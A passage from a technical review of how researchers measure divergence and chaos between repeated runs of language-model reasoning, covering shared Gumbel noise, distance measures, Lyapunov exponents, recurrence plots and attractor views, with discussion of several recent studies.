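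Changing the precision or the seed affects every step, not just the start. Lower precision slightly alters the update rule. A new seed keeps the rule and the starting state the same but changes every random draw, so comparing runs with different seeds measures how much sampling separates them, not how much a small initial gap grows.

### Why the two runs should share their random numbers

People often run reasoning models with sampling, so experimenters can't always rely on greedy decoding and may share random numbers between the two runs instead. One common way to sample a token is to add a random number to each token's score and pick the highest total:

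next token = the j with the largest z_j / T + g_j, where g_j = −log(−log u_j)

Here z_j is the token's score, T is the temperature and u_j is a random number between 0 and 1. The noise values g_j follow a Gumbel distribution, and the method gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The experimenter can save these values and reuse them. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a method for generating altered versions of student essays, records the noise, changes the prompt and replays the noise. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers noise values that could have produced an existing text.

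Sharing the noise makes the effect of a disturbance much easier to see. In the earlier example of three tokens with scores of 5, 4 and 2 at temperature 1, suppose a disturbance raises the second score to 4.1 in one run. With separate random numbers, the two runs pick different tokens about 44% of the time, but they would do so about 43% of the time without the disturbance, so its effect would be very hard to see. With shared random numbers, they pick different tokens about 2% of the time, and the disturbance causes all of those differences.

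Whether two runs choose the same token also depends on the sampling method. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that with Gumbel noise, the second run keeps the original token whenever that token's odds relative to the others have risen. A simpler sampler lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose interval contains a random number. If A, B and C have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, the number 0.69 selects B. If a disturbance changes the probabilities to 10%, 55% and 35%, the same number selects C, even though B has become more likely.

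Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used shared noise to compare different models on benchmarks. They proved that using shared rather than separate noise reduces the variance of the difference between two scores by twice their covariance, which measures how far the scores rise and fall together. In their experiments, sharing noise cut the number of samples needed by up to 75%. The same formula applies when comparing one model with and without a disturbance.

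Shared noise works less well once one run contains an extra token, because the 501st random draw then applies to different points in the two arguments. Any difference still traces back to the disturbance, but the shared draws no longer help keep the runs together. Physicists have a similar problem with randomly jostled particles. *Lyapunov exponents of stochastic systems* (2015) points out that "the same noise" can mean the same push at the same time or at the same place, and that the two give different results for how particles separate.

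Results obtained with shared noise are also easy to overinterpret. In *On the concept of complexity in random dynamical systems*, Loreto, Paladin and Vulpiani consider a particle pushed at random in a landscape with two valleys. Two nearby particles that receive identical pushes move closer together on average, so the Lyapunov exponent is negative. If they receive different pushes, they eventually end up in different valleys. A language model could likewise shrink small disturbances when runs share random numbers and still give different answers in ordinary use, where each run has its own. Error-incoherence measures variation between runs with separate random numbers, so a Lyapunov exponent from shared noise can't explain it alone.

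### First divergence step and pointwise distance

The simplest measure is the first divergence step, the position at which the two runs first choose different tokens:

first divergence step = the smallest t with x_t ≠ y_t

Recording the first token at which two runs differ requires no access to the inside of the model and has no settings to tune. But this measure treats a change from "so" to "thus" the same as a change from "even" to "odd". It also misses any difference in the hidden states before that token and any return to the same argument after it. Some pairs never diverge before generation ends, and leaving them out would make divergence look faster than it is.

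To compare hidden states, most researchers use the cosine distance between the vectors x and y at the same position in the two runs:

cosine distance = 1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Cosine distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. It ignores their lengths, which matters little here because the model rescales vectors before each operation. If the experimenter scales every vector to length one, as Horváth did, the straight-line distance is the square root of twice the cosine distance.

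Pointwise distance assumes that the same position holds the same part of the argument in both runs. A single extra word in one run breaks this assumption. Suppose, as an invented example, that one run contains "The total is even so n must be even" and the other contains "The total is even and so n must be even". Different words are 0.6 apart. After the extra "and", each word is 0.01 from its counterpart in the other run, because the earlier text differs slightly.

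| Word in the second run | Word at the same position in the first run | Pointwise distance | Best match in the first run | Distance to best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total is even | The total is even | 0 | The total is even | 0 |
| and | so | 0.6 | so | 0.6 |
| so | n | 0.6 | so | 0.01 |
| n | must | 0.6 | n | 0.01 |
| must | be | 0.6 | must | 0.01 |
| be | even | 0.6 | be | 0.01 |
| even | (next word) | 0.6 | even | 0.01 |

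If the first run has 100 words and the second repeats all the rest, the pointwise distance jumps to 0.6 at the fifth word and stays there. The average distance is 0.58, although the two runs make the same argument. A reader who saw only the distance curve could easily mistake the jump for a sudden loss of stability.

### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping solves this problem by letting one run pause while the other catches up. It looks for the cheapest way to pair the two sequences without changing the order of either. If gap(i, j) is the distance between token i of one run and token j of the other, the lowest total cost of pairing everything up to those two tokens is

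cost(i, j) = gap(i, j) + the smallest of cost(i−1, j), cost(i, j−1) and cost(i−1, j−1)

The three options correspond to advancing the first run, the second run or both. In the 100-word example, the best alignment pairs "and" with "so" and each remaining word with the same word in the other run. The total distance is 1.56 over 101 pairs, or about 0.015 per pair.

The same tolerance hides real differences. If the extra word had been "not" instead of "and", it could have added just as little to the distance at that point, although the conclusion would have been the opposite. If a run gets stuck and restates one step fifty times, the alignment can pair all fifty with a single step of the other run and add almost nothing to the total distance. But two runs that take the same independent steps in a different order look far apart, because the alignment must preserve order. The total distance also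 grows with length, so comparisons between long and short chains should use the average per pair.

To track how the distance changes over time, Jaca and colleagues apply time warping inside a window that moves along both runs together. This works for small shifts, but if the window is 16 tokens wide and one run digresses for 20 tokens, the matching passages after the digression never appear in the same window.

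Other researchers align whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), which measures how stored information about a user changes a model's reasoning, has another language model label each step and then aligns the labels. *Adaptive Semantic Branching* (2026) aligns steps by the similarity of their sentences. It then finds the point where the average similarity before it most exceeds the average after it, with a weighting that discourages very uneven splits. Brief differences in wording have little effect on this method, which locates where two runs separate permanently. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) avoids the alignment problem in conversations by taking one hidden state per turn and comparing turns with the same number.

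### Turning distances into a growth rate

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent converts a starting distance d_0 and a distance d_K after K steps into an average rate:

Λ_K = (1/K) × log(d_K / d_0)

If the distance between two runs grows from 0.001 to 0.5 in 100 tokens, the exponent is about 0.062 per token. If the distance then stays at 0.5, the exponent over the first 1,000 tokens is only 0.0062. Distances between hidden states always level off because rescaled vectors can only get so far apart. Jaca and colleagues therefore fit their exponent only to the period before the distance levels off, so their result depends on where they decide that period ends.

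Because the formula uses only the first and last distances, it also can't distinguish steady growth from a jump. A gap that stays at 0.001 for 99 tokens and jumps to 0.5 on the hundredth gives the same 0.062. Jaca and colleagues mostly saw jumps, so they put more trust in the first divergence step.

Loreto and colleagues suggest counting the steps a gap of size δ between the runs takes to reach a threshold Δ, then resetting the gap to δ and repeating. The separation rate is log(Δ/δ) divided by the average number of steps. Saturation does not distort the estimate if Δ is well below the level where distances stop growing. The method also works when the two runs use separate random numbers, as long as δ is not small compared with the noise.

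The terminology can be confusing. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) disturbs an internal state by one ten-thousandth of its size and measures the gap 16 steps later. It calls the result a finite-horizon rate, not a true Lyapunov exponent. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) uses "Lyapunov sensitivity" for a ratio of step sizes within one undisturbed run, though it also includes a separate test with real disturbances.

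### Why a small distance may not mean that two runs are close

Hidden vectors from unrelated texts often point in nearly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states and found 0.99 for Qwen3-8B and 0.86 for BLOOM-560M, a small model. A cosine distance of 0.01 may therefore look small, but it is typical of two randomly chosen hidden states in Qwen3-8B.

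A distance is hard to interpret without a baseline, so the experimenter can divide it by the average distance between unrelated texts in the same model and at the same layer. A distance of 0.008 is 80% of the baseline in Qwen3-8B but about 6% in BLOOM-560M. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applies a similar correction, subtracting a baseline for each model and layer from its similarities.

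Anisotropy also affects how far apart runs seem to end up. Horváth compared runs from different prompts and found that their distances fell at first and then hovered around a constant level. For GPT-2 this level was at most 0.26, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.97. Horváth concludes that GPT-2's low level largely reflects how its vectors cluster, and warns against attributing differences in the level to dynamics without a baseline from unrelated texts. The same caution applies to the contraction rate Horváth fitted to these distances.

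Even with a good baseline, a shrinking distance between the newest hidden vectors of two runs does not prove that the runs are converging, because the disturbance may persist in the cache. Jaca and colleagues found that distances between single vectors were noisy and poorly related to differences in meaning. Comparing a window of recent vectors reduced the noise, but it omits older text that the model can still attend to. Before the first divergence step, the experimenter could avoid this problem by comparing the two caches entry by entry, since every position still holds the same token in both runs.

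### Recurrence plots and correlation dimension

Two other tools describe the shape of a single run. A recurrence plot is a grid with a dot wherever the run comes close to a state it was in at another time:

R_{i,j} = 1 if the distance between x_i and x_j is less than ε, and 0 otherwise

A diagonal line of dots means that one stretch of the run closely tracks another. Repetitive motion gives long diagonals, chaotic motion usually gives shorter ones, and pure noise gives mostly isolated dots. Replacing x_j with y_j gives a cross recurrence plot, which compares two runs. In the example with the extra "and", the diagonal would shift sideways by one cell and continue.

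Patterns in recurrence plots are easy to overinterpret. The share of dots on diagonal lines is called "determinism", but *Nonlinear analysis of bivariate data with cross recurrence plots* notes that it does not really measure determinism. In *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis*, Marwan (2010) shows that a process in which each value depends on the previous three plus noise puts 60% of its dots on diagonals. Pure noise can produce a line 17 dots long if the analyst first joins successive values into longer vectors. A smooth chaotic system can have nearly all its dots on diagonals, just like a periodic one. Marwan considers it almost impossible to identify the type of dynamics from a plot's appearance, except for periodic motion and pure noise.

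Jaca and colleagues choose the threshold ε so that a fixed share of pairs, such as 3%, counts as close. This makes plots from different layers comparable, but it also fixes the number of dots, so that number doesn't measure how often a run returns.

Correlation dimension uses the same distances to estimate how many independent directions a run explores. If C(ε) is the share of pairs closer than ε, the dimension D is the exponent in

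C(ε) ∝ ε^D as ε becomes small

Halving ε halves the number of close pairs for points spread along a line (D = 1) and quarters it for points spread over a surface (D = 2). In *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025) measured D for vectors of a model's next-token log-probabilities. D was about 6.5 for encyclopedia articles, about 5 for computer code and more than 10 for text with its words shuffled. Joining several successive vectors made almost no difference to D, so a partial record of the state may be enough for this measure.

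Random processes can also have a low dimension, so a low dimension is not evidence of chaos. The calculation also ignores the order of the points, so shuffling the vectors after they are constructed doesn't change the result. Two runs can have the same dimension while reasoning about unrelated things, so the dimension can't measure how far apart they are.

### Distances between sentences

The last common method ignores the model's hidden states and compares what it wrote. A separate model, called a sentence encoder, turns each sentence a or b into a vector e(a) or e(b), and the distance is

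sentence distance = 1 − cosine similarity of e(a) and e(b)

This gives smoother curves than single-token vectors and works without access to the model's internals. But the distance often reflects wording more than meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed safety check that used such distances to detect whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The check missed all 56 harmful changes. When "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug", the similarity was 0.96. The check did worst on changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should". In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with two harmless extra words. Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

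This is a serious weakness for studying chains of thought, because two runs may diverge at a single "not" or a single wrong number. Frias did find that the best encoders could often tell a reversal from a paraphrase when both shared equally many words with the original, so the encoders do capture some of the difference. In ordinary text, though, a reversal usually changes one word, while a paraphrase changes many. Jaca and colleagues tried three encoders and found no significant differences between their results, so a quirk of one encoder is an unlikely explanation, but all three could share the same weakness.

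## The view that small disturbances grow

Two runs of the same prompt can start from very slightly different numbers because hardware rounds its calculations. On one view, a model magnifies these differences as it writes. The differences have no visible effect at first, but eventually they change a word, which sends the reasoning in another direction. A short chain of thought may end before this happens, so longer reasoning would lead to more varied answers.

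Jaca and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They looked inside a model for the two standard ingredients of chaos: stretching, which separates nearby states, and folding, which keeps the motion within bounds. They then disturbed prompts very slightly and followed the generated text.

### Which parts of the model stretch a disturbance

Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 28 layers and hidden states of 1,536 numbers. For each part of a layer, they computed the Jacobian, a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes very slightly. The Jacobian gives the largest factor by which that part can stretch a tiny disturbance, and the average squared factor over all directions.

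In the feed-forward network, the largest factor was above 1 in every layer. The average was above 1 in all but the first few layers, and both rose towards the end of the network. A simple formula based on the size of the weights and the network's activity predicted the average closely.

Attention is harder to analyse because a disturbance affects it in two ways:

change in output = (change in attention weights) × values + attention weights × (change in values)

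If a disturbance changes only the values, attention averages the changes, and any stretching comes from the fixed matrices around it. But a disturbance can also shift attention from one earlier token to another, and Jaca and colleagues trace the nonlinear part of the stretching to this effect. The effect would disappear if every token put all its weight on a single other token. They measured how evenly the model spread its attention and found 40% to 80% of the possible maximum, so the effect stayed active. Attention's largest stretching factor was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

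Normalization does the folding by dividing a hidden vector by its size. If an earlier operation doubled both the vector and the disturbance, normalization cancels the doubling. It also removes the part of the disturbance that only changes the vector's length. That part still carries forward, because each block adds its output to its original, unnormalized input.

The team disturbed a single token and followed the effect through whole layers. In the middle of the network, the size of the effect was almost exactly proportional to the size of the disturbance. They got qualitatively the same results for the blocks and layers of Phi-4-mini-instruct, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters.

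### What tiny disturbances did to the text

In their experiments on generated text, Jaca and colleagues used greedy decoding and a context window of 3,096 tokens. Their example prompts were requests for a technical review of interstellar propulsion and a discussion of how childhood shapes personality.

In about 90% of the pairs, the two runs produced identical tokens at first, and the distance between their hidden states stayed small or shrank. When their tokens first differed, the distance jumped and soon levelled off. The time before the jump varied widely. In the remaining pairs, the distance changed less regularly.

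The team also found that the trajectories were bounded and had structure. Recurrence plots for the first layer looked much like noise, while those for deeper layers had many short diagonal lines, like plots of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model of convection. Text in a regular format, such as a list of suggestions, produced stripes, and a change of topic often started a new block. The correlation dimension in the last layer was far below 1,536, and sampling at a temperature of 0.6 disrupted the pattern used to estimate it.

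This evidence about shape is weak. Many kinds of motion produce short diagonals, and low dimensions can arise without a feedback loop, since Du and Tanaka-Ishii measured them when a model was only reading encyclopedia articles.

### The attention-window experiment

Jaca and colleagues then limited attention to a window of the most recent tokens and recorded when the disturbed and undisturbed runs first chose different ones:

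| Attention window | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One token | The runs never diverged | The disturbance could not reach later tokens |
| Very small | They diverged almost at once | The disturbed prompt dominated the first choices |
| Intermediate | They never diverged | The prompt left the window before any token changed |
| Large | They diverged after a delay | The prompt stayed within the window |

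They conclude that attention carries the disturbance forward, as it must, because a transformer has no other route from one token to the next. The result for intermediate windows is more informative. Information can move forward by up to one window in each layer, so traces of the disturbance can outlast the window. But if the runs keep choosing the same tokens for 28 windows, no trace remains, and in exact arithmetic the runs stay identical from then on. In these runs, small disturbances died out instead of growing.

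The contrast with large windows suggests another way to describe the full model. Every new token attends to the disturbed prompt again, so the disturbance acts as a slight, constant push as well as changing the starting point. This push can eventually change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, even if it never gets stronger. The window experiment does not distinguish this possibility from real growth.

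### Rounding errors within one forward pass

If small disturbances do grow, rounding would provide a constant supply of them. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied what rounding does during a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. They used Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. They moved a prompt's input vectors x by a small distance ε in a direction v and measured the effect on f, the final hidden state:

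sensitivity = |f(x + εv) − f(x)| / ε

For a smooth function, this ratio settles at a fixed value as ε shrinks. On real hardware, the team found three regimes:

- **Constant.** Below a threshold of about 10^−10 in 32-bit arithmetic, the disturbance has no effect and the output is identical to the last bit.
- **Chaotic.** Somewhat above the threshold, rounding errors dominate. A disturbance either vanishes in the early layers or grows rapidly, and its direction makes little difference.
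- **Signal-dominated.** For much larger disturbances, such as 0.1, the real effect of the change outweighs the rounding, and some directions matter much more than others.

The threshold was similar in all 4,096 directions tested, even though the factor by which the model scales a small change, computed from the Jacobian, ranged from almost zero to 615. With more precise arithmetic, the same regimes still appeared, but at smaller disturbances.

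The large sensitivities come from dividing small jumps in the hidden state by much smaller input steps. When the team moved the input in tiny steps, most of them changed nothing, so the median sensitivity was zero. A few caused a jump, and the mean reached 8.8 million for Llama on a set of factual questions. A jump of 0.00001 over a step of 10^−12, for example, gives a sensitivity of ten million. The top-two margin also barely moved. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, its average and minimum were the same to four decimal places.

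Rounding matters more when two tokens are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is" and adjusted its input vectors until the top two tokens had almost equal scores. They then mapped which token scored highest across a grid of disturbances no larger than 10^−8 in each of two directions. The maps had between 779 and 866 separate regions, and neighbouring points had different top tokens about 16% of the time. A smooth function would typically divide such a small grid into two regions with a clean border.

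The team also found that averaging removes most of this noise. In the model's most sensitive direction, a single measurement gave a sensitivity above 900, which is more than the Jacobian allows. Averaging 100 slightly different passes brought it to about 600, close to the correct value of 615. The erratic behaviour therefore comes from the arithmetic, and the underlying function is much smoother. "Chaotic" here describes the effect of rounding in one pass. Islam and colleagues did not test whether differences grow from token to token. Their results show that rounding can decide a near-tie, but not how often a real chain of thought comes close to one.

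### A Lyapunov exponent for layers

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, say outright that language models are chaotic systems. They define a quasi-Lyapunov exponent between layers m and n:

quasi-Lyapunov exponent = (1/(n − m)) × log(size of disturbance at layer n / size at layer m)

They add "quasi" because a transformer has a limited number of layers, each with its own weights.

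To test whether small disturbances grow, researchers changed one number in one token's hidden state at layer 10, 20, 30 or 39 of a 40-layer Qwen model, then examined every number in the next layer's output. They labelled an output number divergent if it changed by more than the original disturbance. The numbers were mostly convergent in the shallower layers, but many were divergent in the deeper ones. The published example uses a single input, "Cats are animals".

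Labelling each position separately can give the wrong impression of the whole vector. If a disturbance to one position spreads evenly over all 5,120 and changes each by a tenth of the original amount, every position counts as convergent, even though the total length of the disturbance has grown about sevenfold. This may partly explain why Jaca and colleagues, who measured the whole disturbance, saw it grow in the early layers and shrink in the last ones.

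Li and colleagues also set the 5% of activations closest to zero to exactly zero in every layer. Accuracy on 11,528 Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. They treat this as sensitivity to initial conditions, but intervening in every layer changes the system's rule, and even a very stable system can behave differently under a different rule. They define the exponent that matters for long reasoning, which describes growth from one token to the next, but report no measurements of it. They leave chains of thought to future work.

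### The edge-of-chaos claim

A weaker claim is that trained transformers operate at the "edge of chaos", where the largest Lyapunov exponent is close to zero. The idea comes partly from theory about networks with random weights, which Farid summarises. On average, each layer of such a network multiplies small differences between inputs by some factor. If the factor is well below 1, different inputs soon become indistinguishable, and if it is well above 1, similar inputs soon have nothing in common. Very deep networks can be trained only when the factor is near 1.

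Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, provide the best evidence from trained models. They trained models that repeatedly apply the same attention block, mainly to solve Sudoku puzzles. Because the weights are the same at every step, this is a true iterated map. Only models with normalization reached high accuracy, and their exponents clustered around zero, with the largest slightly positive at about 0.1 per step. Models forced to settle down, by lowering a fixed quantity at every step, had negative exponents and were less accurate.

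An exponent of 0.1 stretches a small difference about fivefold over the 16 steps used in training. The results suggest that attention with normalization can work well near the edge of chaos, but a chain of thought is a different process. These models lack the feed-forward networks, position information and causal mask of an ordinary language model, and they revise a whole puzzle in place instead of adding tokens to a growing text.

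The evidence is less direct for full-size language models. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. Their main finding is that a disturbance passing through all the layers ends up in very few directions, about seven out of 4,096 in Llama. Training causes much of this narrowing, which theories about random networks do not predict. In OLMo, the number of directions fell from about 326 before training to 42 after it. They do not claim that the trained models are at the edge of chaos.

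They computed these Jacobians for one token at a time, with no other tokens to attend to. Jaca and colleagues found that runs can't diverge under that condition, so the funnel describes what happens within a forward pass, not what attention carries to later tokens.

Jaca and colleagues conclude that their model operates near the edge of chaos, which makes it harder to explain divergence by the growth of small disturbances. The closer a model is to the edge, the less these disturbances matter over a chain of thought of ordinary length. A disturbance of 0.0001 needs about 180 tokens to reach size one if the exponent is 0.05 per token, but more than 9,000 if the exponent is 0.001.

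### Why stretching in every layer is not enough

The most detailed evidence for the growth view is that attention and the feed-forward network stretch disturbances in every layer. But stretching at every step does not guarantee that a disturbance grows overall. Suppose a rule turns the pair of numbers (x, y) into (2y, 0.1x). Each step doubles a disturbance in y, and the squared stretch factor, averaged over all directions, is about 2. But the step also moves that disturbance into x, where the next step shrinks it to a tenth of its size. Two steps therefore turn (x, y) into (0.2x, 0.2y), so every disturbance shrinks fivefold.

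Fernando and Guitchounts similarly found that, in real transformers, the directions one layer stretches most and the directions the next layer responds to most are about as well aligned as random directions. Farid followed Pythia, a family of small open models, through training and found that each layer came to stretch disturbances more, but the stretched directions of neighbouring layers became less aligned. Multiplying the layers' largest stretching factors together would therefore greatly exaggerate how much a disturbance grows.

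*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) shows how much the largest stretching factor per step can exaggerate true growth. Jones kept the prompt fixed and fed models a weighted average of the possible next tokens instead of one chosen token, which makes it possible to calculate exponents properly. Some settings of a small Qwen model gave chaos, while others gave repeating loops. The largest stretching factor per step was typically about 20 in the chaotic runs and 13 in the repeating ones, so a large factor was almost useless for telling them apart. True growth in the chaotic runs was typically only a factor of about 1.35 per step. Jones also stresses that ordinary generation with a growing context is a different system, so the positive exponents do not carry over to it.

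### Does the distance between runs grow exponentially?

A direct test must measure growth across tokens. Jaca and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the distance between each pair of runs, but most of the fits were poor because the distance jumped. They suggest that a disturbance builds up unseen until it changes a token. But the distance they measured often shrank before the token changed, so they inferred the growth during this period rather than observing it.

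The measurements don't rule out growth either, because they cover only the newest hidden vectors and not the cache. The disturbance could also grow in a few directions that have little effect on the overall distance.

Varying the size of the disturbance would be a better test. If the exponent is 0.05 per token, a disturbance a thousand times smaller should delay the first different token by log(1000)/0.05, or about 140 tokens. If the disturbance doesn't grow and changes the output only when two tokens are almost tied, the first different token should take about a thousand times longer to appear, because close enough ties are about a thousand times rarer. The sizes in the main experiments ranged only from 0.00025 to 0.0005, and rounding prevents much smaller ones in 16-bit arithmetic.

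Rounding may be a problem for disturbances this small. Jaca and colleagues define a disturbance's size as its length over the whole prompt, so a disturbance of 0.0004 to a 60-token prompt changes each number by only about a millionth. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers near 0.02 are about 15 millionths apart, so rounding would erase many such changes and exaggerate others. The window experiment used an even smaller disturbance of 0.0001. Repeating the experiments in 64-bit arithmetic would show whether the pattern remains.

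Jaca and colleagues are more careful in their discussion than in their abstract. They describe their results as evidence for the possibility of deterministic chaos, and say that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the largest exponent. They treat exponents and dimensions as tools for comparison, not precise properties of the model. They also acknowledge that their trajectory results come from one small distilled model. Farid's survey covers their paper but still lists the token-to-token exponent as unmeasured.

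Their example prompts also have no single right answer, so the results do not show whether diverging runs make different mistakes. The runs in *The Hot Mess of AI* differed in far more than rounding, so their answers could be inconsistent even if the models did not amplify small disturbances.

### What chaos can mean when the number of states is finite

Another objection is that, in principle, exact greedy decoding isn't chaotic in the textbook sense, whether the context window is fixed or grows without limit. With a fixed window, the number of possible contexts is finite, so decoding must eventually repeat itself. Jaca and colleagues ran a model that has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens with a window of 3,096 tokens, which allows about 10^16,042 contexts. A context that grows without limit never repeats, but the state gains new numbers at every step, so the usual definitions of bounded motion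 and an attractor don't fit.

The objection rules out permanent chaos but has little bearing on a run of a few thousand tokens. A system can go through a chaotic transient, a long period of irregular behavior before it settles. Jones followed 384 apparently chaotic settings for 100,000 steps. In 65 of them, the loop began to repeat after 600 to 97,500 steps. Over a finite run, a claim of chaos can reasonably mean that small differences grow exponentially on average and that the motion has not yet begun to repeat. This is weaker than the textbook definition, but experiments can test it.

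A system can behave irregularly even when infinitely small disturbances die out. *Stable chaos* (2009) describes systems that do this for a limited time despite having a negative Lyapunov exponent. Larger disturbances can still spread in these systems. Researchers can detect this with a finite-size exponent, which measures the growth rate separately for disturbances of different sizes. According to *Linear and nonlinear information flow in spatially extended systems*, the rate in such systems is negative for very small disturbances and positive for larger ones.

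This may be a better comparison for generated text. A slight change to a hidden state usually leaves the next word the same, but a changed word is a large disturbance that every later token can attend to. The comparison is imperfect, because in most of the pairs that Jaca and colleagues studied, a tiny disturbance did eventually change a word. Still, it is a reason to measure how often a tiny disturbance changes a word separately from how far the reasoning moves once a word has changed, since a single Lyapunov exponent would mix the two together.

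## The view that generation settles into attractors

Two runs can also end far apart in a system that shrinks most differences. On the attractor view, generation tends towards a few stable outcomes, such as a repeated sentence or an answer that the model keeps returning to. Runs stay apart if they enter the basins of different outcomes, but within a basin they become more alike and small disturbances make little difference.

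### How a contracting system can separate two runs

Under the rule x → 1.5x − 0.5x³, the valley with two low points described earlier, each step multiplies x by about 1.5 when x is near zero. The gap between sequences that start at 0.01 and −0.01 grows by about that factor per step at first, and the sequences then settle at 1 and −1. Sequences that start at 0.01 and 0.02 separate at nearly the same rate, but both are in the basin of 1, so the gap between them later vanishes.

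| Step | Sequence from 0.01 | Gap to the sequence from −0.01 | Gap to the sequence from 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.152 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.529 | 1.059 | 0.320 |
| 12 | 0.893 | 1.787 | 0.105 |
| 15 | 1.000 | 2.000 | less than a millionth |

Over the first five steps, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent is about 0.40 per step for both gaps, so early growth doesn't indicate whether two runs will end apart or together. Neither case is chaotic, because the system is sensitive to small differences only at the border at zero.

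### Distances that fall to a plateau

The broadest measurements of contraction in generated text come from Horváth, who assumes that the expected distance d between two runs obeys

d(t+1) ≤ λ d(t) + ε, with λ between 0 and 1

Here λ is the share of the gap that survives a step, and ε is the new separation that each step can add, for instance through sampling. Applying the inequality t times gives

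d(t) ≤ λ^t d(0) + ε(1 − λ^t)/(1 − λ)

The effect of the starting distance fades, and the long-run distance is at most ε/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, that limit is 0.2. If the inequality holds with equality, runs that start 1 apart move to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, while runs that start 0.01 apart move to 0.105, 0.153 and 0.176. A gap of 0.01 can grow twentyfold even though each step halves the existing gap. The mathematics is standard, and Horváth's contribution is to apply it to generated text and images.

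The text experiments used nine small models, the largest with about 3 billion parameters, and 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, news sites and synthetic text. Horváth ran each model at nine temperatures from 0 to 1.5 and recorded a hidden state from the second-to-last layer every ten tokens. To estimate λ and ε, Horváth paired runs from different prompts, averaged the distances over 1,000 pairs, and fitted a straight line that predicts each average distance from the one before. Three of the models gave these values:

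| Model | Temperature | λ | ε | ε/(1 − λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Phi-2 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Phi-2 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 1.16 |

Horváth warns against reading λ literally, as a measure of how much of a gap between runs remains after every ten tokens. On that reading, the last two rows would mean that 87% of a gap remains for Phi-2 under greedy decoding but only 10% at temperature 1, so randomness would make the model contract more strongly. Most of the 100 recorded points come after the distances have levelled off, so the fit mostly reproduces the height of that plateau. λ therefore mainly reflects how long a fluctuation around the plateau lasts, not how fast the runs first approached each other. For the same reason,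 the close match between predicted and observed long-run distances doesn't confirm the theory.

Another apparent confirmation follows partly from how it was calculated. Using the prompts with two swapped words, Horváth subtracted ε from each new distance before calculating a Lyapunov-like exponent. If d(t+1) is close to λ d(t) + ε, this subtraction leaves about λ d(t), so the exponent must be near log λ. The ε term also reflects more than noise, because the paired runs started from different prompts, which makes it positive even under greedy decoding.

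The fall in distance before the plateau could happen because the texts drift into repetition or bland prose. Horváth made the models keep writing past the point where they might have stopped. Horváth did not measure repetition or variety in the text, and says the link to either is untested. Attractors would be expected to produce a plateau, but so would any bounded set of vectors.

### Frozen, periodic and noisy text

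Repetition is the most visible candidate for an attractor. Johnson and colleagues studied where it occurs by generating 12,000 continuations of up to 300 tokens from 11 models (four sizes of GPT-2, six of Pythia, and Llama-3.1-70B), using five prompts and a range of temperatures. They compared the sentences within each text and sorted the texts into six classes. Frozen, sparse, periodic and intermittent texts return to earlier sentences in some pattern, while complex and noisy texts mostly do not.

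At low temperatures most texts were recurrent. Complex or noisy texts became the majority at a temperature between 0.43 and 0.56 in every model, and made up about 93% of texts at temperature 1. Johnson and colleagues emphasise that entropy, a measure of disorder, peaks at this transition and then falls as temperature rises. They measure the entropy of the split between the two groups of texts, which always peaks when the groups are equal in size, so its fall doesn't mean that the texts themselves become more orderly.

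How the text changed from repetition to noise as temperature rose depended on the prompt and the model. On one prompt, Llama-3.1-70B mostly produced frozen text at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.8, and a comparison with near-greedy decoding indicated that a little randomness had made the text more repetitive. On another prompt, Pythia-12B's text went from frozen to sparse to intermittent before it became noise.

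They also looked for a direction in the hidden states that tracks repetition. In Llama-3.1-70B, they computed it by subtracting the average hidden state of the least repetitive quarter of their training runs from that of the most repetitive quarter. On 140 separate test runs, a run's average position along this direction predicted how repetitive it was, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Part of this correlation is unsurprising because temperature affects both quantities, but within a single temperature it was still 0.57.

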